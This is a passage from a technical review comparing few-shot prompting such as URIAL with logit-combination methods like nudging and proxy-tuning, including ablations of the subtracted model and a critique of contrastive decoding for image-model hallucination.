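| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL beats tuning on the first answer only for the two base models on which Lin and colleagues had reported wins. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-answer score rises by 0.10 with URIAL and by 1.59 with tuning. Fei and colleagues attribute nudging's losses on Llama-3 to Meta's later tuning, which they say taught skills as well as style. That explanation fits these scores, because URIAL's prompt can't teach those skills.

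The follow-up scores are even worse, but much of the problem is fixable. URIAL's examples all end after one answer, so they don't show how a conversation continues. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples with a second question and answer, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

They also tested the method's components separately, and two of the results matter for anyone measuring a base model. The first is that most of what looks like the prompt's effect may come from the decoding settings. URIAL's published code always takes the most probable token and penalises repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer, against 7.00 with the full prompt. A base model run without those settings is therefore a weaker baseline than it needs to be. The tuned model scored about the same whatever the settings.

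Nearly all of the prompt's benefit comes from the example answers. Leaving out the written instructions made no clear difference. Mistral scored 6.94 when shown the three answers without their questions, almost the same as with the complete examples. It scored 5.90 with only the questions, which is worse than with no examples (6.52), and 5.04 when each answer was paired with the wrong question.

Better examples help, up to a point. Zhao and colleagues added random examples from a high-quality dataset and found that the first-answer score stopped improving somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. It worked better to try 100 candidates as a fourth example and keep the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more rounds raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. They also selected these examples using MT-Bench's own questions, though with a different judge. On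 a separate test, AlpacaEval 2.0, the same additions raised Llama's win rate only from 7.28% to between 8.16% and 8.61%, and two of the three extended prompts lowered Mistral's win rate.

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) automated the restyling in *RIDE*. They measured how much adding each candidate example to the prompt changed a judge's ratings, then had GPT-4o rewrite the best candidates in several styles. Examples of ordinary questions raised the ratings by an average of 0.18 points with their original wording, and by 1.02 after GPT-4o made the answers longer and friendlier and divided them into an introduction, steps and a summary. The best sets of three examples beat the strongest earlier prompt by up to 0.22 points out of 5 on URIAL's benchmark and 0.32 on MT-Bench.

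How close a prompt comes also depends on how well the developer tuned the model that serves as the reference. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, ran URIAL on two families in several languages. These are the English averages over the five quality ratings:

| Base model | Zero-shot | URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
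| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

Prompting with three examples nearly matches tuning on EuroLLM 9B, the better of the two base models when prompted, but falls well short on Llama 3.1 8B. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the gap reflects Llama's training on human preferences, which EuroLLM did not have. With 12 examples, EuroLLM 9B slightly outperformed its tuned version, and Llama 3.1 8B's deficit shrank from 0.76 to 0.48.

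Small models benefit less reliably from prompting. With URIAL, 13.4% of Llama 3.2 1B's outputs were still unusable because they ran to the 2,048-token limit or contained unrequested code. This matters less for model combination because the model to be steered is usually large.

### Nudging against URIAL

Fei and colleagues ran the contest directly. They gave the large base models URIAL's three-example prompt and compared them with nudging on the 11 standard benchmarks. Nudging had only the short zero-shot instruction. With the raw base and the guide alongside, the averages are:

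| Family | Raw base | Guide | Base with URIAL | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 16.2 | 40.8 |

(The paper's summary table gives 47.6 for Llama-2 with URIAL, but the 11 separate scores average 46.6.)

Nudging clearly wins all three averages, but its gain is smaller when measured against a prompted base model. Nudging improves the raw Gemma-2 model by 57.9 points, while a fixed prompt alone improves it by 47.4, a difference of 10.5 points. For both Llama-2 and Gemma-2, the prompted base model is a stronger baseline than the guide.

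Much of nudging's remaining lead comes from two symbolic puzzles, last-letter concatenation and Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't turned it over. On Coin Flip, Llama-2 scores 57.4 with nudging and 9.2 with the prompt, far below the raw model's 47.7. Without the two puzzles, nudging's lead over the prompt falls from 11.3 points to 5.1 for Llama-2, and from 10.5 to 6.5 for Gemma-2. The prompt scores higher than nudging on MMLU and ARC-Challenge in both families. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, Llama-2 scores 63.9 with the prompt's examples and 57.4 with nudging.

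A stricter test compares nudging with the best of the raw base, the guide and the prompted base on each benchmark. Against the first two alone, nudging's average lead was 10.8 points for Llama-2, 14.4 for Gemma-2 and 6.0 for OLMo. Adding the prompted base cuts those leads to 4.5, 5.6 and 3.4. Choosing the best baseline by test score favours the baselines, as noted earlier, but adding a prompted base that nobody had adapted to the tasks still removes about two fifths to three fifths of the lead.

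On open-ended instructions, the order changes:

| Family | Base with URIAL | Nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.39 | 4.24 |
| Gemma-2 | 4.45 | 4.41 |
| OLMo | 3.25 | 3.28 |

These are averages of the five quality ratings, out of 5. Prompting is ahead in two families, and only the Llama-2 difference is much larger than rounding error. URIAL was built for this kind of task, and here the guide has no visible benefit over a prompt.

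### Why the prompt failed on OLMo

The prompt lowered OLMo-7B's score from 71.0 to 3.1 on CommonsenseQA, from 38.5 to 1.3 on questions about sports, and from 22.4 to 0.0 on Coin Flip. Fei and colleagues report that the prompt led OLMo to treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them.

The likely cause is the example about torturing a friend, whose answer is a refusal. It is one of URIAL's three examples, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that base models strongly imitate the answers in their prompt. A stronger model can apparently match the type of answer to the type of question, but OLMo-7B often couldn't. On the open-ended instructions, which look more like the examples, its prompted score was about level with nudging's.

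Fei and colleagues conclude that one fixed prompt may not transfer between model families. That's a fair criticism of fixed prompts, and nudging did work in all three families without any change to its instruction. But 16.2 is a poor estimate of what prompting can do for OLMo. A few trial questions would have exposed the refusals, and Lin and colleagues had already published scores for a remedy, a one-example version of URIAL that keeps only the renewable energy question. That version scored 4.62 out of 5 on Llama-2-70B, against 4.74 for the full prompt. Nudging's 24.6-point lead over prompting on OLMo is therefore due more to this prompt than to nudging. Its 9.5-point lead over the guide is the better measure of nudging on OLMo.

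### Worked examples for mathematics

A chat prompt is also a weak opponent on maths, because nothing in URIAL shows a calculation. The natural prompt for GSM8K is a few solved word problems, and developers routinely publish such scores for their base models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma 2*, report 74.0 for the 27B base model with five examples, and 76.9 for Llama-3-70B. For Llama-2-70B, the commonly quoted figure is 56.8 with eight. Next to the scores from the nudging paper, they look like this:

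| GSM8K | Raw base, zero-shot | Base with URIAL | Base with solved problems | Nudging, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 10.0 | 47.3 | 56.8 (as commonly quoted) | 46.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 6.7 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.7 | not reported | 76.9 | 68.5 |

Adding five solved problems to the prompt raises Gemma-2's score by 67.3 points, compared with 67.9 from the guide. With five solved problems, the Llama-3 base model outscores both nudging and the tuned 8B guide, which scored 73.3. On Llama-2, even the chat prompt scores slightly higher than nudging. The large base models could evidently do most of the arithmetic without the guide.

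The columns come from different test set-ups, so differences of a few points mean little. Fei and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 questions and the last-number rule, while the few-shot scores come from other evaluation code with its own rules for stopping and for finding the answer. The solved problems in the few-shot prompts also show the model the expected format. A proper comparison would use one pipeline for all four columns, but it would be very unlikely to make the raw scores of 10.0 and 6.7 a sensible starting point.

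The same base model can score very differently on ARC-Challenge depending on the set-up. *Gemma 2* reports 71.4 for the 27B base model with 25 examples, while Fei and colleagues measured 90.1 with URIAL. The two figures come from different ways of posing and marking the questions, so the 19-point gap doesn't show that URIAL's three conversational examples work better than 25 relevant ones.

The prompt also requires solved problems to use as examples. GSM8K includes 7,500 training questions with solutions. A user with an unusual task might have to write five good examples by hand, which takes perhaps an hour. A user who can't predict what the questions will be has to use a general prompt or a guide instead.

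### Why proxy-tuning used no examples

Liu and colleagues say they prompted every model zero-shot because the Llama-2 Chat models had trouble following the format of examples in the prompt. Examples would therefore have handicapped the guide, the directly tuned reference, and the combined system.

Giving every system the same prompt, a standard way to keep a comparison clean, favours the tuned models here because they have learned to answer questions without examples and the base model hasn't. The base model gains the most from examples, but the shared prompt omits them to protect the Chat models. It would be fairer to give each system the prompt that suits it.

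Prompting the base model makes a large difference on GSM. Proxy-tuning raised Llama-2-70B from 9.6 to 32.0, about halfway to the directly tuned model's 51.8. With URIAL, the same base model scored 47.3 in Fei and colleagues' test, 15 points above the proxy-tuned score. The commonly quoted few-shot score is higher than the tuned model's, so using it as the baseline would leave no gap to close.

That comparison puts proxy-tuning at a disadvantage, since its 32.0 might also improve with a better prompt. A result from Fei and colleagues hints that it would. They ran proxy-tuning on Llama-2 with their own instruction, which asks the model to walk through its reasoning, and measured 42.5. They used only 200 questions and the top 100 tokens from each model, so the change of prompt may not explain the whole 10-point difference. The raw base model and the guide barely differed between the two papers.

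### What each option costs

| | URIAL or few-shot prompt | Nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | Large base model | Large base model and guide |
| Extra running time | Small once the prompt is cached | About 15% |
| Context used | 1,011 tokens for URIAL | Almost none |
| Access needed | Text | Text and top probability |
| Work beforehand | Writing and testing the prompt | Finding or training a guide, choosing a threshold |

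A fixed prompt adds about a thousand tokens to every question, but in practice the model processes them only once. The software stores the intermediate results for the prompt and reuses them for each new question, a technique called prefix caching. The stored results take up memory, and each new token still has to attend to them, but a prompt of this length adds little memory use or computation. Retrieval loses this benefit because its examples change with every question.

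The 15% figure for nudging also depends on caching and was measured on Llama-2-70B with a 7B guide. When Fei and colleagues ran nudging through an ordinary text interface instead, the large model kept writing past the points where the guide took over, so between 48% and 76% of the tokens it generated for open-ended instructions were wasted.

Context length is the more serious limit. URIAL takes about an eighth of Gemma-2's 8,192-token window, which leaves plenty of room for a question and its answer, but the window can be too small for long documents or many examples. Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that 24 examples ruined the output of EuroLLM 1.7B, probably because they filled most of its 4,096-token window.

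Proponents of guides object to prompting mainly because prompts take work to design, and the OLMo results support this objection. But guides also have to be chosen carefully. In the nine-model experiments described earlier, Gan and colleagues found pairs in which nudging did worse than the base model alone. A few dozen validation questions are enough to detect a bad prompt or a bad guide, and the prompt is quicker to replace.

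### The missing cell

Fei and colleagues' comparison has two ingredients, a prompt and a guide, so there are four possible systems. For Gemma-2, the paper reports three of them:

| Gemma-2, average of 11 benchmarks | Short instruction | URIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 12.4 | 59.8 |
| Large base model with guide | 70.3 | not reported |

Most papers on combination leave out the same cell, and many also leave out the one above it. Without the fourth system, the table can show whether the prompt or the guide does better by itself, but not whether someone who already has a good prompt should add a guide. The gain from adding one is the fourth system's score minus 59.8.

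It isn't obvious how adding a good prompt would affect nudging, because the prompt and the guide both get the base model to open its answer well, work in steps and stop. The prompt should make the base model more certain about the words that do this, so its top probability would fall below the threshold less often and the guide would write less. The score might stay near 70 with fewer interventions, which would be more efficient. It might rise, if the guide still helped in places the prompt doesn't reach. Or it might drop towards 59.8, if the prompt made the base model confident where it still needed the guide. Counting the guide's tokens with and without the prompt would help to tell these cases apart.

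The effect of a prompt in proxy-tuning depends on which models receive it. If all three do, the small untuned model will also start to sound like an assistant, so its logits move closer to the guide's and the contrast term shrinks where the prompt has already changed the style. If only the large base model receives the prompt, the contrast term keeps its full size and pushes towards a style that the base model has already adopted. Liu and colleagues had trouble with Chat models and examples, which is a reason to try prompting only the large base model first. Nudging makes this easy because it already formats the question separately for each model.

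Hayase and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, described earlier, does include this baseline. With five solved problems in the prompt, the combination still beat the better of its two models by 21 points. This is better evidence for combining models than a much larger gain over an unprompted base model would be.

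## What the subtracted model contributes

Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning keep three models in memory. The large base model and the guide could each answer a question alone, but the system keeps the small untuned model only to subtract its scores. Comparisons with single models, prompted or not, can show that the three work well together, but not whether two would have done as well.

Measuring what the subtracted model contributes requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces only that model and keeps the large base model, the guide, the prompts, the decoding settings and the questions the same. Dropping the subtracted model could save a good deal of time. In tests by Fei and colleagues through an interface without caching, proxy-tuning took 5,330 seconds for 100 GSM8K questions, while a plain average of the large base model and the guide took 3,026.

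### Ways to change the subtraction

Let $s_L$, $s_G$ and $s_S$ be the logits of the large base model, the guide and the small untuned model, and let $p_L$ and $p_G$ be the first two models' probabilities. The full formula is $\text{softmax}[s_L + s_G - s_S]$. These are the main variants:

| Variant | Next-token distribution | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Large plus guide | $\text{softmax}[s_L + s_G]$ | Whether the subtraction matters at all |
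| Averaged probabilities | $\tfrac12 p_L + \tfrac12 p_G$ | Whether any simple mixture would do |
| Guide weight changed | $\text{softmax}[s_L + \lambda s_G]$ | Whether a stronger guide can replace the subtraction |
| Unrelated model subtracted | $\text{softmax}[s_L + s_G - s_U]$ | Whether the subtracted model has to be the guide's own starting point |
| Filter only | $\text{softmax}[s_L]$ over tokens with $p_L \ge \beta \max p_L$ | How much comes from discarding unlikely tokens |

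The first variant is the cleanest ablation, but it also sharpens the distribution, because removing the subtraction raises the sum of the weights from 1 to 2. If each model gives one token odds of 3 to 1 over another, their summed logits give odds of 9 to 1. This sharpening doesn't affect greedy decoding, but with random sampling, sharper distributions often score better for reasons unrelated to the guide, so a fair control would use half the sum.

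The last variant applies to methods that include a token filter. Proxy-tuning as published has none, but several related methods do, and the filter matters a great deal.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the next token could be A, which has the right fact in the right form, B, which has the right form but the wrong fact, or C, which has the right fact in the wrong form. The logits are invented:

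| Token | Large base | Guide | Small untuned | Large plus guide | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right fact, right form) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B (wrong fact, right form) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C (right fact, wrong form) | 5 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The large base model picks C and the guide picks B. Adding their logits still gives C, because the guide's −1 isn't low enough to offset the large model's 5. Only the full formula picks A.

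The guide scores C at −1, but the small untuned model scored it at 2, so the subtraction captures the full 3-point drop from tuning. The guide also scores B one point above A, as the small untuned model did. The subtraction cancels this preference, which comes from the small model's weak knowledge.

Averaging the probabilities also fails, giving 15% for A, 36% for B and 49% for C. Giving the guide more weight can work, since any $\lambda$ between 1.5 and 2 picks A. At 1.75, the totals are 3.75 for A, 3.5 for B and 3.25 for C. So the third model isn't strictly necessary, even in an example built to favour it. But the range of $\lambda$ that works is narrow and would differ from token to token, whereas the full formula needed no adjustment.

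Small changes to the numbers make the subtraction useless or harmful. Each cell lists the scores for A, B and C in that order:

| Case | Large base | Guide | Small untuned | Large plus guide | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2, 0, 5 | 1, 2, −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 4: picks C | 3, 1, 2: picks A |
| Useless | 4, 0, 5 | 1, 2, −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 5, 2, 4: picks A | 5, 1, 2: picks A |
| Harmful | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 4, 0, 1 | 8, 5, 1: picks A | 4, 5, 0: picks B |

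In the useless case, the large base model gives A a higher score, so adding the guide alone is enough to make A win. In the harmful case, the large base model and the guide each pick A, but the full formula picks B. The small untuned model already scored A as highly as the guide does, so the contrast term for A is zero. Tuning raised B's score by 3 points, and the formula adds all 3 to B.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of the same problem. The word "unicorn" is two tokens, and after the first, the large and small models both give the second a probability of about 99%. Contrastive decoding scores a token only by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Here the difference is 0.0006, which is lower than for many bad continuations. Proxy-tuning is less exposed to this problem because its sum still includes the large model's own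 score.

Proxy-tuning does worse than its own guide on code, and the reason may be similar, since the small untuned model could already write some Python. The large base model could also be the cause. Running the large model plus the guide without the subtraction would help distinguish these explanations.

### Large ratios on unlikely tokens

Subtracting logits means dividing probabilities, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be very large. Li and colleagues found that after one prompt, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. The ratio is about 37,500, the highest of any token at that position and far above the ratio for the correct continuation, "1961".

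When both models give a token a very low probability, neither probability matters to a model generating text alone, because the token will almost never appear. But subtracting the logits depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is mostly noise because models learn little about tokens this rare in a given context. A tenfold error in either estimate changes the difference in logits by 2.3.

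In proxy-tuning, the guide's probability for each token is multiplied by the ratio of the large model's probability to the subtracted small model's. If the guide gives a token one chance in a billion, multiplying by 37,500 still leaves less than 4 in 100,000, so greedy decoding would not select it. With sampling, though, tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each get a small chance at every position, and these chances add up over the hundreds of positions in a long answer.

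Li and colleagues deal with this through a filter they call the adaptive plausibility constraint. It keeps only the tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the top token's:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{head}} = \{\,w : p_L(w) \ge \beta \max_{v} p_L(v)\,\}$$

With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the filter keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. When the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, no other token can pass the filter, so the contrast has no effect. This also fixes the "unicorn" problem.

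Mitchell and colleagues tested a gentler filter on emulated fine-tuning with Llama-2. They took the guide's most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. For every other token they set the ratio of large to small to 1, which leaves the guide's own probability in place before rescaling. GPT-4 then counted the factual errors:

| Total probability kept | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
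|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

The best setting removes 0.011 errors per prompt, or about one error per 90 prompts. The two stricter settings raise the error count by 16 or 17%. Mitchell and colleagues describe the benefit as modest, which seems generous given that two of the three settings made factuality worse. Noise in the tail was probably a minor problem here. The stricter settings may do harm because they also remove the large model's influence on some reasonable tokens.

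A large ratio on an unlikely token can also be an intended effect of the guide. Liu and colleagues trained one guide on maths solutions that put four hash marks before the final answer. The large base model was unlikely to write them on its own, yet over 99.7% of the proxy-tuned answers used that format. A filter based on the large model's probabilities could have removed the hash marks. The filter in emulated fine-tuning avoids this risk because it uses the guide's probabilities.

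### Plain averaging against proxy-tuning

Fei and colleagues compared proxy-tuning with averaged probabilities on the same 11 benchmarks as nudging, using up to 200 questions from each:

| Family | Averaging | Proxy-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 48.0 | 53.2 | +5.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 65.9 | 61.2 | −4.7 |
| OLMo | 36.9 | 36.3 | −0.6 |

Averaging, which does not use the small untuned model, beats proxy-tuning in two of the three families. One of those is OLMo, where the result is effectively a tie because each method wins five benchmarks and both score zero on the remaining one. The Llama-2 result is the most consistent, with proxy-tuning ahead on all 11 benchmarks.

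Averaging's lead over proxy-tuning on Gemma-2 comes entirely from three benchmarks. It scores 49.3 against 25.3 on last-letter concatenation, 65.5 against 51.0 on StrategyQA, and 65.0 against 51.5 on sports questions. The two methods are about level on the other eight, though proxy-tuning is better by 3.5 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on MMLU.

However, the two methods didn't get the same information. To imitate a commercial interface, averaging used only each model's five most likely tokens, and halved a token's probability if it appeared on only one list. Proxy-tuning could use only tokens in all three models' top 100. The limit on proxy-tuning may be more serious, because it excludes tokens that the guide strongly favours, perhaps including the hash marks, if either of the other models ranks them below 100.

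The comparison also changes two things at once, because averaging drops the subtraction and replaces a product of probabilities with a mean. If proxy-tuning wins, either change could be responsible. The most useful variant to add would sum the large model's and the guide's logits, with no third model, to separate the two effects. The current results show that the subtraction isn't reliably worth using when the full logits are unavailable.

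### What the earlier ablations removed

The proxy-tuning formula comes from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which did run ablations. *DExperts* steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text using an expert trained on harmless online comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. It added twice the difference between their logits to GPT-2's. The subtracted model was therefore trained to produce toxic text, whereas in proxy-tuning it has not been tuned.

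One ablation generated text from the expert alone. Another kept the anti-expert and used the base model in the expert's place, which gives

$$\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{anti-expert}}\right]$$

with $\alpha$ still at 2. The paper repeated both ablations for positive sentiment, with experts trained on film reviews and $\alpha$ at 3.2:

| System | Toxic continuation (lower is better) | Positive text, neutral prompts | Positive text, negative prompts |
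|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.520 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 79.8% | 43.8% |
| Base and anti-expert | 0.191 | 60.7% | 4.4% |
| Base, expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 94.5% | 36.4% |

The toxicity figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The anti-expert alone achieves 84% of the full system's reduction in toxicity, and the expert alone achieves 14%. For sentiment, the expert alone does better than the anti-expert alone, and on negative prompts it also beats the full system. A plausible reason is that avoiding toxicity means suppressing something specific, which a subtracted model can identify, while continuing a negative prompt positively requires a model that can write positive text. Instruction-following seems closer to the sentiment task.

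The expert still matters for quality in the toxicity test. When the base model replaces it, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rises from 32.4 to 52.0, and the phrasing becomes less varied. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. Their expert and anti-expert both learned from online comments, so subtracting one from the other cancels the style of such comments and leaves mostly the difference in toxicity. The base model was trained differently, so subtracting the anti-expert from it also penalises ordinary features of comments. The same argument favours subtracting the model the guide was tuned from in proxy-tuning, rather than an unrelated small model.

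Neither ablation combines the base and the expert without the anti-expert, which would be the equivalent of large plus guide. "Expert alone" is the same as the guide baseline. The paper did use the same token filter for every system, sampling only from the most likely tokens that make up 90% of the probability, so the filter can't explain the gains.

Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's scores from a large model's, without a guide. Li and colleagues point out that replacing the small model with a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same score, turns the method into a search for the text the large model finds most probable. Greedy decoding from the large model is therefore close to an ablation of the small model, though the full method used a wider search that kept five candidate texts.

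Greedy decoding produced much more repetitive text and scored lower on automatic measures of coherence and similarity to human writing. This is reasonable evidence that subtracting the small model helps with open-ended stories and articles, where greedy decoding is known to do badly. Li and colleagues also report that subtracting a simple model based on counts of short word sequences hurts quality, because its mistakes are too unlike the large model's.

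### Subtracting a damaged view of an image

The most thorough tests of a subtracted term come from models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. Several popular remedies run the same model twice, once on the normal input and once on a damaged one, and combine the logits:

$$(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{normal}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{damaged}}$$

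The damaged run is supposed to bring out the hallucinations, so that subtracting it removes them. To produce this run, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. All three also use the plausibility filter.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined why these methods do well on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the correct answers are yes and half are no. POPE draws on several image collections, including COCO and GQA, and its adversarial questions ask about absent objects that would fit the scene. These are results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, with greedy decoding:

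| Run | COCO random: accuracy | COCO random: "Yes" answers | GQA adversarial: accuracy | GQA adversarial: "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Damaged input (VCD) | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Damaged input (SID) | 79.0% | 23.6% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |

The damaged runs produce more "No" answers instead of bringing out hallucinations, apparently because the model can no longer detect the object. Subtracting this preference for "No" pushes the final answer towards "Yes" whether or not the object is there. This raised accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model started with too few "Yes" answers, and lowered it on the GQA questions, where it already had too many.

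Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that can't reduce hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. On COCO, they tested three models on three sets of questions, and the second sham beat VCD in all nine comparisons. For LLaVA-7B on the random set, it scored 89.6%, a point above VCD. On image collections where the answers were already more balanced, the shams often lowered accuracy, as VCD did.

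Their other finding concerns random sampling, which many papers on these methods used. When asked whether an image contained a mobile phone, the model gave "No", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the filter's cutoff is 9.12%, which removes "Yes" and makes the model always answer "No". The improvement comes from the filter turning sampling into greedy decoding, not from the contrast.

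To measure this, Yin and colleagues ran sampling with the filter and no subtraction. Their COCO results for LLaVA-7B look like this with greedy decoding alongside:

| Question set | Sampling | Sampling with filter only | VCD with sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.6% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.1% |
| Popular | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 83.6% |

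On the random set, VCD scores 4.2 points higher than sampling and 0.7 points higher than greedy decoding, which is simpler and needs only one run of the model. Compared with greedy decoding, VCD gains nothing on the popular set and loses 2.5 points on the adversarial set.

The paper overstates the filter's share somewhat. It puts the filter's benefit on GQA at about 2.5%, but the nine gains in its table range from 1.2 to 1.6 points. They average 1.4, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. So the filter alone gains more than the complete SID and ICD methods, and about 70% as much as VCD. The remaining gain on COCO fits the shift towards "Yes".

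Tests beyond POPE support the critique. With greedy decoding, VCD and SID both did worse than the unmodified model on the broad image benchmark MME, on two captioning tests and on open-ended questions. With sampling, the filter alone did better than either method on all of them.

### Does the subtraction find the errors?

A sham can match a method's score without working the same way, so the subtraction might still target hallucinations to some degree. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and examined its "Yes" answers, of which about 260 were wrong and 3,453 were correct. If the subtraction targets hallucinations, it should push the wrong answers away from "Yes" more strongly than the correct ones.

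They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets the stronger push away from "Yes". A value of 0.5 means that the push is unrelated to whether the model is hallucinating. They also replaced each method's varying push with one constant, the method's own average, on every question:

| Measure | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
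| Average push towards "Yes", wrong answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average push towards "Yes", correct answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Accuracy with the method | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy with its average as a constant | 86.5% | 84.9% | 86.4% |

Greedy decoding scored 85.5%. The shift VCD applies is unrelated to the errors, and it moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "Yes". Using the same shift for every question improved accuracy for both VCD and SID. The best constant shift reached 86.9%, although Bendre and colleagues chose it using the same questions they tested it on.

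Bendre and colleagues also checked that the test could have detected a useful effect. An artificial push, designed to act against objects that were probably absent, reached an AUROC of about 0.89. The test could also have detected a targeted component added to a method's own push, even if that component were 9 to 24 times smaller than the push. They explain the null result by noting that the damaged run still contains much of the information about whether the object is present, so this information largely cancels when one run's logits are subtracted from the other's.

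SID deserves a little more credit than it has been given. It pushes all answers strongly towards "Yes", but the push is twice as strong for correct answers as for wrong ones, so it carries some information. A fairer comparison would give SID its own tuned constant too.

For captions, Bendre and colleagues compared the methods with filter-only sampling on 500 images. The score is the percentage of captions that mention an absent object, so lower is better:

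| Method | LLaVA-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with filter only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding is best for every model. The filter alone beats the contrastive methods in five of six comparisons, so the subtraction usually makes the captions worse.

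"Near-greedy" overstates the filter's effect on long text. Bendre and colleagues measured the overlap in distinct tokens between sampled and greedy answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaVA, the overlap was 0.34 without the filter and 0.41 with the usual $\beta$ of 0.1. It reached 0.97 only with $\beta$ at 1, where the filter keeps just the top token. Removing only the least likely tokens can evidently prevent many invented objects while leaving the text quite different from greedy output.

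Another control replaced the contrast term with random noise of the same average size and spread. The noise version of VCD scored 51.4 against VCD's 57.2, and the noise version of SID scored 51.5 against SID's 51.8 (lower is better). This mostly tests the filter again, since the noise averages close to zero and the filter stays in place.

They also report that the contrast raised the scores of hallucinated objects in the captions more often than it lowered them. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because raising a word's score makes it more likely to appear in the caption. Their analysis of the ten leading candidates at each step avoids this problem. In seven of nine pairings of model and method, the contrast moved most real and most hallucinated objects in the same direction. SID on LLaVA was the clearest exception, raising 58.7% of the real objects and lowering 61.2% of the hallucinated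 ones. It was also the only pairing that beat the filter in the caption test. The subtraction may help there, although greedy decoding still scored better with half the runs.

### Which doubts apply to text-only guidance

In proxy-tuning, the contrast term carries the effect of the guide's training, and the hash marks show that it can transfer something the large model would not have produced. The methods in the image studies subtract a damaged run from a normal run of the same model, so they add no new training. Their results therefore don't show that proxy-tuning's contrast term contributes nothing.

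The filter also can't explain the main proxy-tuning results. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding for every system in their instruction-tuning tests, as did Fei and colleagues, so there was no sampling for a filter to improve. Mitchell and colleagues did sample, but without a filter in their main experiments. The filter could still explain the gains of any text method that samples with a filter and is compared with unfiltered sampling, so such a method needs two extra baselines, the filter alone and greedy decoding.

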